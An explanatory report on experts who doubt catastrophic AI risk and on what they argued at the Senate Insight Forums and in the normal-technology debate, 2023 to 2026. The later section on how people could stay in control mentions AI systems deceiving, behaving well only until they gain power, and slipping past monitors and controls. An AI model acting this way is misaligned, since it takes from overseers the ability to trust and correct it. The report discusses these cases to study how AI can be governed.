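# How experts who doubt catastrophic AI risk have influenced AI policy, 2023 to 2026

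## Who are the sceptics, and what do they disagree about?

Since 2023 many governments have written rules and guidance for artificial intelligence (AI), and experts have argued over which dangers they should deal with first. One camp gives priority to catastrophic risk, the possibility that AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, through misuse or through the system's own behaviour. A looser group of academics, engineers and commentators thinks this is the wrong place to start. Journalists tend to call them sceptics, though several dislike the word, and they agree on little beyond the doubt itself. Some want governments to deal first with the harm AI is already doing. Some expect AI to matter as much as electricity did and to spread about as slowly. Others mainly fear that alarm will lead to rules that hold back research and start-ups.

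### The statements they were answering

*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter the Future of Life Institute published in March 2023, asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop by themselves. The signatories, who included researchers and technology executives and numbered 31,810 by the Institute's count, objected to a race to build "ever more powerful digital minds" that nobody could reliably control.

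The one-sentence statement in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (30 May 2023) called on the world to treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as a priority on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but nobody from Meta's leadership.

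The difference in length affected the argument that followed. The organisers kept the May statement short on purpose. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), they wrote in a preamble that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a succinct text might help. More than 350 people had signed when Goudarzi (2023) reported on it for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The statement contained no policy, so a critic could dispute only its ranking of the risk. The March letter made many demands, including new regulators, independent audits, watermarks for synthetic media and liability for harm that AI causes. The first group of critics to reply rejected the reasons for the letter but still wanted a good part of what it demanded.

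### Critics of present harms

The letter's first footnote began by citing a 2021 paper, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", about the harms of large language models, the programs behind chatbots. Its authors were Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, the computer scientists Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, and the linguist Angelina McMillan-Major. According to TIME, Gebru lost her post as co-lead of Google's ethical-AI team in 2020 after she refused to take her name off the paper (she says Google fired her; Google says she resigned). She later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR).

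On 31 March 2023 the four published a reply through DAIR (2023). They wrote that the harms of AI "are real and present" and come from the people and corporations that deploy it. They thought the letter's signatories had overlooked three of these harms: the exploitation of workers together with the mass taking of data, the flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They also argued that talk of digital minds is itself harmful, because it exaggerates what the systems can do, leads people to trust the output too readily, and shifts blame from the builders to the machine when something goes wrong. They wanted companies to have to disclose their training data and model designs and answer for what their products put out, and they wanted the people most affected, such as migrants, gig workers and artists, to have a say. This is the present-harms framing, the view that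 policy should start from harms already occurring, such as discrimination, surveillance, labour exploitation and concentrated corporate power.

The reply was somewhat unfair to the letter, whose signatories had raised propaganda and job losses and asked for liability. But they had left out labour conditions and the taking of data, and had given more weight to future harms. The disagreement is mainly about which harms should come first. Mitchell, by then at the AI firm Hugging Face, told Reuters (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*) that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

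Other members of this group work closer to government. Deborah Raji, a computer scientist, is known for auditing commercial face-analysis systems for racial and gender bias. Alondra Nelson, a sociologist, led the White House science office for part of 2022 and oversaw its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The AI Now Institute in New York studies the power of large technology companies. Not all of them share Gebru's tone, which has not softened. Goodman and Shaikh interviewed her for *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (2026), two days after President Trump and the leading AI executives signed voluntary safety standards. Gebru told them that executives market unreliable products as superintelligent and lobby to police themselves, so that nobody holds them liable under existing laws. She called the result regulatory capture, where rules meant to restrain an industry come to serve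 its leading firms.

### The normal-technology view

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor take a different position in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. They mainly argue that AI is transformative in the way electricity was, that it spreads through the economy over decades, and that ordinary policy can govern it. They do not rule out catastrophe, but they call the scenario in which an AI system escapes human control "speculative", meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero and that further research could settle the matter. Meanwhile, they want governments to build resilience, which is society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm whichever model or person caused it. They reject nonproliferation, which means limiting who may build,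 release or obtain dangerous AI capabilities.

If AI is a normal technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue, then inequality, job losses in particular occupations, mass surveillance and the concentration of power matter far more than the catastrophes. Gebru shares many of these concerns, but there is friction between the two schools. Audrey Watters (2026), who writes about education technology, attacked the label from the present-harms side in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*. She noted that Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier published a book titled *AI Snake Oil*, and asked what had changed to make the snake oil normal. Calling AI normal, she argued, repeats the old story of inevitable progress, in which the public must adapt to decisions that corporations and militaries have already made. She allowed that hers might be "a very ungenerous reading", and it is, since Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly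 reject technological determinism and call their view a prescription as much as a prediction. But they do differ from her in asking how institutions can absorb AI well, whereas Watters and DAIR still consider it an open question whether to build these systems at all.

### Innovation-first sceptics

Innovation-first sceptics argue that catastrophic risk is overstated and that the greater danger is regulation that slows research, start-ups and open models. Andrew Ng, who helped start the Google Brain research team and co-founded the online-course company Coursera, is probably the best known of them. The group also includes Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and was for years Meta's chief AI scientist, and Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington.

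Ng restated his view in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving Anthropic, warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Asianet Newsable reported that Ng called fears of extinction "much more science fiction than science" and said the industry had amplified them before, partly to win publicity and influence regulation. He accepted that AI brings real risks, including cyberattacks, and wanted companies to treat these as engineering problems, with better testing and safeguards.

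Ng and Gebru therefore suspect the same companies of the same trick, but they draw nearly opposite conclusions. Gebru wants courts and regulators to enforce existing law against the firms, while Ng wants officials to stop letting the firms frighten them into new rules.

### One doubt, several remedies

The groups' practical interests differ most visibly over open-weight models. Anyone can download and run these models' trained parameters, so the developer cannot recall them after release.

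| Group | Catastrophic risk | Regulation | Open-weight models | Large AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present-harms critics | A distraction from harm happening now, and good marketing for the firms | More of it: disclosure, liability, protection of workers | No common line; DAIR asks for disclosure of data and design | The main source of the harm |
| Normal-technology view | Speculative; prepare through resilience | Ordinary rules for particular uses; no licences to build models | Broadly in favour, for competition and defence | A danger when power concentrates in a few of them |
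| Innovation-first sceptics | Science fiction, or too remote to legislate for | As little as possible on the models themselves | Strongly in favour | Suspect when they ask for regulation, otherwise welcome |

If a government proposed requiring a licence to train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, Narayanan and Kapoor would oppose the plan because it would leave the market to a few firms, and Ng because it would slow everybody down. Gebru would see it as incumbents writing their own rules. If the government then dropped the plan, all of them would find the outcome acceptable, and nobody could tell from the outcome alone whose argument had worked, if any had.

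Policy disputes often do not divide people by whether they fear extinction. For example, DAIR has asked since 2023 that companies be required to disclose how they build their models. Narayanan and Kapoor count transparency among the measures that help whichever view of AI turns out to be right, and the signatories of the pause letter wanted it too. Resistance to a disclosure requirement would come from the innovation-first side, which tends to see it as paperwork that large firms can afford and small ones cannot.

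The groups also have no long history as a movement. Narayanan and Kapoor write that people who doubt catastrophic risk came together in 2024, particularly during the fight over an AI safety bill in California. They write that some of the bill's opponents were companies protecting their own interests, while many of the scholars who opposed it thought the state was exceeding its legitimate authority based on premises they did not share.

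### People who fit badly

Narayanan rejects the label. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, he and Kapoor asked readers not to let the essay's title "fool you into thinking we are AI skeptics", and in a 2026 conversation with Yascha Mounk for Persuasion he said that existential threats are a valid worry and that he was glad people research them. He doubts that change will come so fast that the usual tools of policy should be thrown out. Bender objects to the label for another reason, complaining in Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* that news coverage treats industry insiders as the experts and puts critical voices in a "sceptics box".

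Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who co-directs Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, is harder to place. In a conversation about the February 2025 Paris summit, reported in Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights A Shifting Policy Landscape* (2025), her slogan was that governments should lead with "science, not science fiction", which sounds like Ng. But she also wanted them to "create guardrails yet protect the innovation", and she co-led an expert report for California that treated severe risks from frontier models as serious enough to plan for. She doubts the more lurid scenarios but accepts regulation, so officials can quote her in support of quite different policies.

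Some sceptics also have a financial interest in how AI is regulated. Li co-founded a start-up, World Labs, and Ng runs a fund that builds AI companies, so both stand to lose from heavy regulation. LeCun worked at Meta until late 2025, while the company was giving away the weights of its Llama models, and his defence of open release matched his employer's strategy. None of this refutes their arguments, and the executives who warn of extinction have commercial interests too. But when a government adopts LeCun's position on open models, the cause may be Meta's lobbying rather than his influence.

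A few others fall between these groups. Sara Hooker, a former Google researcher who co-founded the company Adaption, told NDTV in *Extinction Not A Credible Risk* (September 2026) that misinformation and unequal access worried her more than extinction. She objected that a handful of large companies would dictate the terms of any slowdown, a concern about power similar to Gebru's, and said a slowdown would be "largely a cosmetic statement" because capable models are already in circulation. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the industry's claims, signed the pause letter in 2023 and doubts the predicted timing of AI's dangers more than the dangers themselves. In Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*, he said Coxon exaggerated what AI would do soon but gave a "disconcerting (and plausible)" account of thinking inside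 two leading laboratories.

### The instruments of policy

Expert advice can end up in several kinds of official text, which differ a good deal in whom they bind and how long they last.

- An executive order is a written instruction from the US president to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, and a successor can cancel it: Joe Biden signed one on AI in October 2023 and Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025.
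- Agency guidance is a document in which a government department explains how it will apply existing law, or in which the White House budget office tells departments how they may buy and use AI.
- A summit declaration is a statement that governments sign at the end of an international meeting. Nobody can enforce it, though a refusal to sign carries a message, as when the United States and the United Kingdom stayed off the Paris text in 2025.
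- An advisory panel is a group of experts whom a government or the United Nations appoints to write a report. It has no power of its own, but its members usually cite their evidence.
- A state law is a statute that a US state legislature passes and, as a rule, the governor signs. It binds companies that do business in the state unless Congress overrides it.

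## How can anyone tell whether an expert changed a policy?

An expert changed a policy if it would have come out differently had the expert kept quiet. Agreement between an expert and a policy is easy to find but proves little, because rival groups may welcome the same decision, as they did when the licensing plan was dropped, and officials may have wanted it before any of them spoke. Nobody can rerun events without the expert, so historians and political scientists collect the evidence that remains and compare explanations for the decision.

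### Kingdon and Haas

The political scientist John Kingdon interviewed people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington, and in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) he described three processes that run more or less separately. In the first, officials come to see some condition as a problem. In the second, specialists develop proposals, often for years. The third is politics, which changes with elections, the public mood and pressure from organised interests. A proposal has a good chance only when all three come together, usually for a short time after a crisis or a change of government. On this account, an expert may write the proposal that a government adopts, but an election may be the reason the government adopts it. Kingdon also thought it futile to look for the origin of an idea, because every source has an earlier one.

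In a 1992 article in *International Organization*, Peter Haas asked when experts matter as a group. He described "epistemic communities", networks of recognised specialists who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards of evidence and a practical aim. He argued that officials turn to such a network when they face a problem they do not understand, and that its members gain lasting influence if they take government posts. Haas wanted researchers to trace what the members did, identify the outcomes their advice had ruled out, and look for other explanations of the officials' choices. By his definition the AI sceptics are not one community, though the present-harms critics come close to being one on their own.

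### Three grades of influence

Claims that an expert changed a policy can be sorted by the strength of the evidence.

- **Documented influence**: the policy text or the decision maker names the expert or the work as a reason.
- **Plausible influence**: the expert had access, and content and timing match, but nobody has found an attribution.
- **Coincidence**: the policy agrees with the expert, but other causes explain it better.

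The usual evidence for the first grade is a citation, but citations can mislead because officials sometimes decide first and then look for a respectable source to cite. An official's own account of what changed her mind is better evidence, particularly if she had earlier taken the other side.

Appointments and testimony show that an expert had access to policymakers. An appointee may draft the text, as Nelson's office did with the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, while a witness gets a few minutes and no vote. Matching text is stronger evidence when the wording is unusual. If a rule repeats a threshold that only one scholar had proposed, the match is evidence of influence, whereas many people could have suggested "transparency". Timing mostly helps rule out influence, since an argument that appeared after the draft cannot have shaped it. The last check is for other causes, such as a powerful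 company that wanted the same thing or a view that the officials already held.

### The Senate's AI Insight Forums

All three groups of sceptics took part in one of the largest consultations on AI that the US Congress has held. In June 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic majority leader of the Senate, said that ordinary committee hearings would not be enough for AI and promised a series of "Insight Forums". He hosted nine between September and December with the Democrat Martin Heinrich and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Fortune (2023) reported 165 guests. The meetings were closed to the press, and senators could not ask questions at the first one. Schumer responded to critics of the guest list by telling the Senate that he had "a balanced and diverse group at the table" (Axios, 2023).

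In *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*, Miller (2023) pieced together who attended the forums and what they said. Raji attended the first, as did the heads of Meta, OpenAI and Tesla. Nelson attended the second, as did Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who a week earlier had published a manifesto that seemed to equate regulating AI with murder. Narayanan and Mitchell attended the fourth, on high-impact uses. Ng attended the eighth, on doomsday scenarios, along with Bengio and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who had also signed the pause letter.

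Narayanan told the fourth forum that some kinds of AI, such as software that screens job candidates by analysing video of them, do not seem to work for anyone. He asked lawmakers to require disclosure of how well such tools perform and to consider minimum standards for high-stakes decisions. Mitchell wanted more time on data and consent. The forum had sixteen guests and lasted two hours, and several people in the room told Miller that the head of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, got a notable share of the time. At the eighth forum, Schumer gave each guest thirty seconds to state a "p(doom)", their estimate of the probability that AI ends in catastrophe. Russell complained afterwards that the guests who said zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest in the answer.

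The four senators published their conclusions on 15 May 2024 in the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), usually called the roadmap. Its largest number is a target of at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on AI outside defence, which the senators credited to the final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. That credit documents the influence of the commission, which Congress had set up years before. The commission's chairman, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, attended two of the forums, but his attendance doesn't prove the influence, since the figure was in the commission's report before the forums began.

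The sceptics' requests are much harder to find. Narayanan's has a partial match, since the senators encouraged committees to place case-by-case requirements, including transparency and testing, on high-risk uses "if necessary". They proposed no minimum performance for tools that make decisions about people; the closest they came was advising companies not to release systems that fail industry standards. This is at most a weak case of plausible influence, because civil rights leaders in other forums also asked for testing. The senators' support for a federal privacy law that would cover consent seems to match Mitchell's concern more closely, but it is better described as coincidence, because a House committee had approved such a bill in 2022 and nearly everyone at the sixth forum wanted one.

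Nelson had a seat in the second forum, and her Blueprint was by then the best-known American statement of rights-based policy, which requires checks and remedies where automated systems affect people's rights, opportunities or access to services. The senators did not build on it. On discrimination, they acknowledged "that some have concerns about the potential for disparate impact". Nelson called the result "stripped of our shared values of public benefit, corporate accountability", in a response collected in *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024). Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who helped write the Blueprint and also sat in the second forum, said the senators had paid "lip service" to civil rights and ignored what the executive branch had already done.

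Innovation-first sceptics had more reason to be happy with the roadmap's emphasis. Hodan Omaar, a policy analyst at a pro-innovation think tank and a guest at the eighth forum, said the roadmap showed that Congress was listening to those who wanted the United States to lead in AI. Her comment shows that she agreed with the roadmap, but it isn't evidence that sceptics influenced it. Schumer had called his plan the SAFE Innovation Framework before he invited anyone. The sceptics also didn't get everything they wanted. The senators asked committees to work out when governments should require tests before a model's release, when to put export controls on powerful systems, and when an AI system would be dangerous enough to classify as secret, like nuclear data. Matt Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, complained to Miller and Hendrix about provisions aimed at "overhyped,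 unempirical apocalyptic risks".

The senators did credit their guests as a group, introducing their advice on testing "in light of the insights provided by experts at the forums". But those experts had disagreed about nearly everything except the need for more research, so the senators credited nobody in particular. Outsiders can also check some of the requests in the participants' written statements, which are listed in documents such as the Office of Senator Chuck Schumer's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*. No such record exists of what the senators thought of them.

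*Put the Public in the Driver's Seat* (2024) came out five days after the roadmap. Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, wrote this "shadow report" with AI Now, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and ten other organisations, and Bender was among the scholars who endorsed it. The coalition set out eleven areas for legislation, from racial justice and immigration to competition and climate, with links to 206 sources, but declined to analyse the roadmap in detail. It argued that industry had steered the process, noting that 41% of the participants had ties to the technology industry and that four of the largest firms had spent about $64 million on federal lobbying in the previous year.

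That is good evidence of access and means, but it doesn't show that a lobbyist changed any particular passage. By the standard applied to professors, the companies' influence on the roadmap is therefore plausible but not documented. The roadmap's vagueness has other explanations too. According to IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, Young said the group had embraced vagueness where that was necessary to reach agreement. Two Republicans and two Democrats would probably have written cautiously about discrimination even without lobbyists. Lawfare reported that Schumer defended the roadmap by saying he had only ever meant it to inform the committees that would produce legislation. Whatever the explanation, Nelson and Mitchell gained little from taking part.

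### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Critics who focus on AI's present harms also make a claim about their opponents' influence, arguing that talk of extinction takes attention away from harms already happening. The philosophical paper *Big bang, low bar* uses the example of a 2023 editorial in which *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Some critics objected to the Bletchley summit that November for the same reason. The worry predates ChatGPT. In 2016, Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo warned in *Nature* that misguided fears about AI could misdirect resources.

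The best test so far concerns the public. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online survey experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. They assigned people to read five news headlines with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms, or its benefits, or to read nothing as a control. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that only the content would differ. Participants then rated AI's capacity to cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how serious they would be.

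As one would expect, the extinction headlines raised the rating of AI's capability to cause catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. They did not clearly lower concern about present harms. In the first study, they raised the rating of AI's capability to cause such harms by 0.18 points. In the third study, the rise was 0.12 points, which was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing. In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than catastrophe, and more likely to do so.

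One result favoured the critics. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the seriousness of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After the correction, the p-value for this difference, the probability of a gap at least that large if the headlines had no effect, was 0.051, just over the usual limit of 0.05. In the third study, which was partly a check on the second, the rating was 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance. The paper's title therefore makes a stronger claim than its data support. In the text, Hoes and Gilardi write only that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, and Hoes said in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

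The experiments also don't test most of what the critics were complaining about. Five headlines are little exposure compared with years of coverage. Respondents can call every risk serious, whereas a Senate committee that spends its spring on one bill has less time for another. The participants were ordinary people recruited online, not officials, editors or funders. *Nature*'s editors could accept every figure and still say that ministers had spent their time on the wrong danger. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people come to treat AI as human, similarly concludes that the result counts against distraction in individual minds but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The same review cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing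 AI can make documented harms harder to see.

The Senate forums are a small piece of evidence that talk of extinction did not crowd out officials' attention to present harms. One of the nine sessions dealt with doomsday, and some participants in it argued that work on short-term harms would build the institutions needed for long-term ones. Civil rights groups found that the roadmap neglected their concerns, but in the replies Miller and Hendrix collected, they blamed the priority given to industry and defence rather than talk of extinction.

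### Counting seats and citations

A better test for officials would be to count how many people they hear from each camp, but the available counts sort people by employer. Miller counted 108 attendees at the first six forums, with 44 from industry (41%, the same share as in the shadow report), nearly 40 from civil society and 14 from universities. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of the Senate's "Oversight of AI" hearings of 2023 and 2024, also sorts witnesses by sector and lists both Marcus and Bengio under "Academia, Tech Industry". At the eighth forum, Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen's firm, both count as industry, although Anthropic's chief executive had signed the extinction statement and Casado is a prominent critic of AI alarm.

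The forum's guests can be counted by known opinion, but the result depends on who is included. Raji, Nelson, Mitchell, Narayanan, Andreessen, Casado and Ng make seven sceptics. The four on the other side are Bengio, Russell, Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, and Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction. That side grows to six if it includes Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of Tesla, who signed warnings while running AI companies. If the count also includes the civil rights leaders and trade unionists who spoke about discrimination and jobs, most of whom have no known view on extinction, the present-harms side outnumbers everybody else. Most of the 165 guests belong to no camp.

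Citations are easier to count. Overton, an index of policy documents launched in 2019, lets researchers see how often those documents cite a scholar's work. *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (2026) describes the counts as a measure of attention from policymakers, "or at least from authors of policy documents", who are often not the policymakers themselves. The counts also miss advice that experts give in meetings, and a document that cited Narayanan to reject his view would raise his total as much as one that adopted it.

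## What does the normal-technology view ask of governments, and who has taken it up?

Narayanan and Kapoor have given governments more detailed advice than any other sceptics. Most of it is in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. The essay lays out a worldview without trying to answer every opponent, and describes what they considered the median outcome without attaching probabilities to it. Their advice rests on their expectation that change will be slow and humans will stay in control, and on their July 2024 argument that nobody can estimate the chance of extinction well enough to base policy on the estimate.

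### Why they expect change to be slow

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish three stages of AI progress. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Diffusion is the spread of the products through society, which often requires firms to reorganise and sometimes requires new laws. Most benefits and harms arise when people use AI, so in their view the speed of diffusion matters more than the speed of invention.

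They think safety concerns slow the adoption of AI wherever mistakes could do serious harm. With colleagues, they had collected about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will offend again, and found that most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. The more complex a model is, the harder it is to foresee how it will fail. Epic, a hospital software supplier, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed highly accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly relied on diagnoses that doctors had already made.

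Elsewhere, habits and organisation slow adoption. One study found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that most used it rarely, and it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. They expect AI to follow a similar path to electricity, which hardly showed in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central generating station. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

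Innovation is slow for a different reason. Developers often have to learn from the real world. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of driving, collecting data and driving better, but the process took more than two decades because the companies could not let the cars make dangerous mistakes on public roads. In many offices, the knowledge a developer would need is not written down.

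Narayanan and Kapoor are less definite about invention. They note that AI researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas, and they expect AI to take over AI research gradually, with no single moment when it begins to improve itself. But they say their main argument would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast, because products and habits would still lag behind.

Critics have mostly attacked this last claim. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the very rapid progress scenario AI 2027, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that Narayanan and Kapoor had studied the most cautious users, while the boldest set the pace. A hospital may take years to buy a sepsis tool, but the group cited a study in which 76% of doctors already used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. The group is most concerned with use by AI companies, politicians and their staff, and the military. An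 AI company can use its newest model to speed up its own research as soon as the model works, with few regulators to satisfy and no customers to persuade.

This is a good reply, since the evidence about electricity concerns whole economies, and an AI laboratory can reorganise itself much faster than an economy. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that better methods still have no effect on the world until somebody uses them. The disagreement is therefore about how much harm a very capable system could do, or how much power it could gain, while only a few organisations were using it.

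Some of their evidence is also out of date. In April 2025 they described AI's effect on real software engineering as hard to measure but apparently modest. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, counters that some companies now write very little code by hand and that Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, has written about 90% of its own code. Narayanan and Kapoor have kept to their view of software engineering jobs, and their list of their own work includes a June 2026 essay titled *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*. Companies can write little code by hand and still need engineers, but such quick change in one industry is awkward for a theory in which innovation is slow.

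The theory has done better on the economy as a whole. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (May 2026), the journalist Derek Thompson observed that three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, American economic growth was average and unemployment was below 5%. Employment and wages were still rising even for radiologists, whose work had seemed easy to automate. But he also raised the possibility that AI will soon build better AI, which Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thought 60% likely by 2028.

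### How people could stay in control

In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that power is what matters, and they define it as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern people differ little in body from their distant ancestors but have far more power because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the usual view among people who fear a superintelligence, that intelligence is a single scale on which AI will pass humans as humans passed other animals.

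The two writers accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely. They argue that a capable system becomes a catastrophic danger only if it acquires a great deal of power, and that people can prevent it from doing so. Those who fear superintelligence doubt that anybody could keep power from a sufficiently capable system, so they rely on alignment, which means designing a system to do what its developers or users intend.

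Narayanan and Kapoor think alignment has a limited part to play, as does having a person approve every decision the system makes. That person would soon approve decisions without checking them, or the firm would lose business to a less careful rival. Between these extremes, they list many methods that engineers already use. Auditors can test a system before and after release, operators can monitor it as it runs, and circuit breakers can stop it if it crosses a safety limit. Engineers can also make actions reversible and follow the principle of least privilege, which gives each program only the access its task requires. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this kind of supervision to make up a growing share of human work, much as factory workers moved from manual labour to minding machines.

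They also doubt that developers can train a model that nobody can misuse. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information showing whether the user is a marketer or a thief collecting passwords. They would therefore rely mostly on defenses where attacks arrive, such as email filters, browser protections and staff training.

The same defences would help if a system pursued harmful aims of its own, but Narayanan and Kapoor think organisations would usually catch such a system earlier. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might steal them or ignore traffic laws, and its owners would then shut it down. They expect organisations to test a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones, an assumption that the security incidents of 2026 would cast doubt on. They acknowledge that a system might behave well only until it gained power, and that researchers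 have already observed some deception in leading models. They regard this as an engineering problem, and think developers have an advantage because they can examine the system from the inside.

The AI Futures Project agrees that such controls would help while AI remains close to human ability, and would use them to gain time. It compares the problem beyond that point to spying. An intelligence agency has excellent computer security but must also make sure its own officers are not working for the enemy. Ordinary security assumes the defender knows who is friendly and the attacker has modest resources, and a hostile superintelligence would break both assumptions.

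Narayanan and Kapoor anticipate this objection and argue that AI will not be much more capable than people who use AI themselves. They offer two tests of this claim, predicting that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is Not Normal Technology* reports that both predictions are already failing. On forecasting, it cites an estimate by the Forecasting Research Institute that language models will match the best human forecasters by mid-2027. Matching them would not falsify the prediction, but it would come close. On persuasion, it cites a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4 usually beat humans in debates when it had personal information about its opponent. People can change their minds in a debate without acting against their own interests, so the experiment does not test that part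 of the prediction. The post also links suicides to chatbots, but these individual cases include no comparison with human persuaders, so they do not test it either.

Narayanan and Kapoor say their essay leaves out military AI because much of the relevant information is secret and the dynamics are different. The AI Futures Project counts the armed forces among the three users that matter most, and the LessWrong post notes that American forces already use AI widely. The rule that a system must be proven on small tasks first seems least likely to hold when two armies fear each other, a case for which Narayanan and Kapoor offer no advice.

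### Why they distrust the probabilities

Forecasters and researchers often express the risk of AI catastrophe as a probability, such as a 10% chance that AI causes extinction within a few decades. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not act on such numbers. They reasoned that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so a government that relies on a probability must be able to explain where it came from. They could find only three ways to explain such an estimate.

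The first is induction, in which a forecaster counts similar past events, as an insurer does when estimating a driver's risk from the accidents of comparable drivers. Extinction by AI has no comparable past events. Forecasters have tried using the extinction of animal species and the industrial revolution, but no one can infer from either whether people will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it.

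The second way to estimate a risk is to deduce it from a reliable theory. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid wipe out a civilisation, but they can calculate how often a huge one should strike because they have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as size increases. AI risk depends on technical progress and on how people govern it, and nobody has a theory of these that is good enough for such a calculation.

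Estimates of catastrophic AI risk rest on judgement, and they vary widely. In late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which AI experts and experienced general forecasters estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100.

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| General forecasters | close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

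The participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' reasons and found mostly speculation that anyone might offer.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's good record on other questions gives a government little reason to trust their estimates of very rare dangers. In their example, two forecasters, F and G, predict events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%, and so greatly exaggerates very rare dangers. The two differ on only about one event in a hundred, and by at most one percentage point. If ε is G's minimum, here 0.01, F's average score is better by roughly ε², or 0.0001, when forecasts are scored by the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Under the Brier score, which is the squared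 error, the gap is roughly ε³, or 0.000001.

Random error hides a lead that small. The variance of a single score is about 0.1, so the random error in an average over N forecasts is about √(0.1/N). That error must be much smaller than F's lead for the lead to stand out. This takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ forecasts with the logarithmic score, or about a hundred million, and 1/ε⁶ with the Brier score, or about a trillion. Nobody could detect G's exaggeration from any real record.

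Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too high. People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. The logarithmic score used to grade forecasts also imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives a probability of zero to something that then happens, so a forecaster who is unsure has reason to choose a higher number. If officials multiply an inflated probability by billions of lives, or by all the people who might ever live, almost any restriction will seem worthwhile. Narayanan and Kapoor do think that forecasts of economic effects or test results could help governments, because people can check those forecasts.

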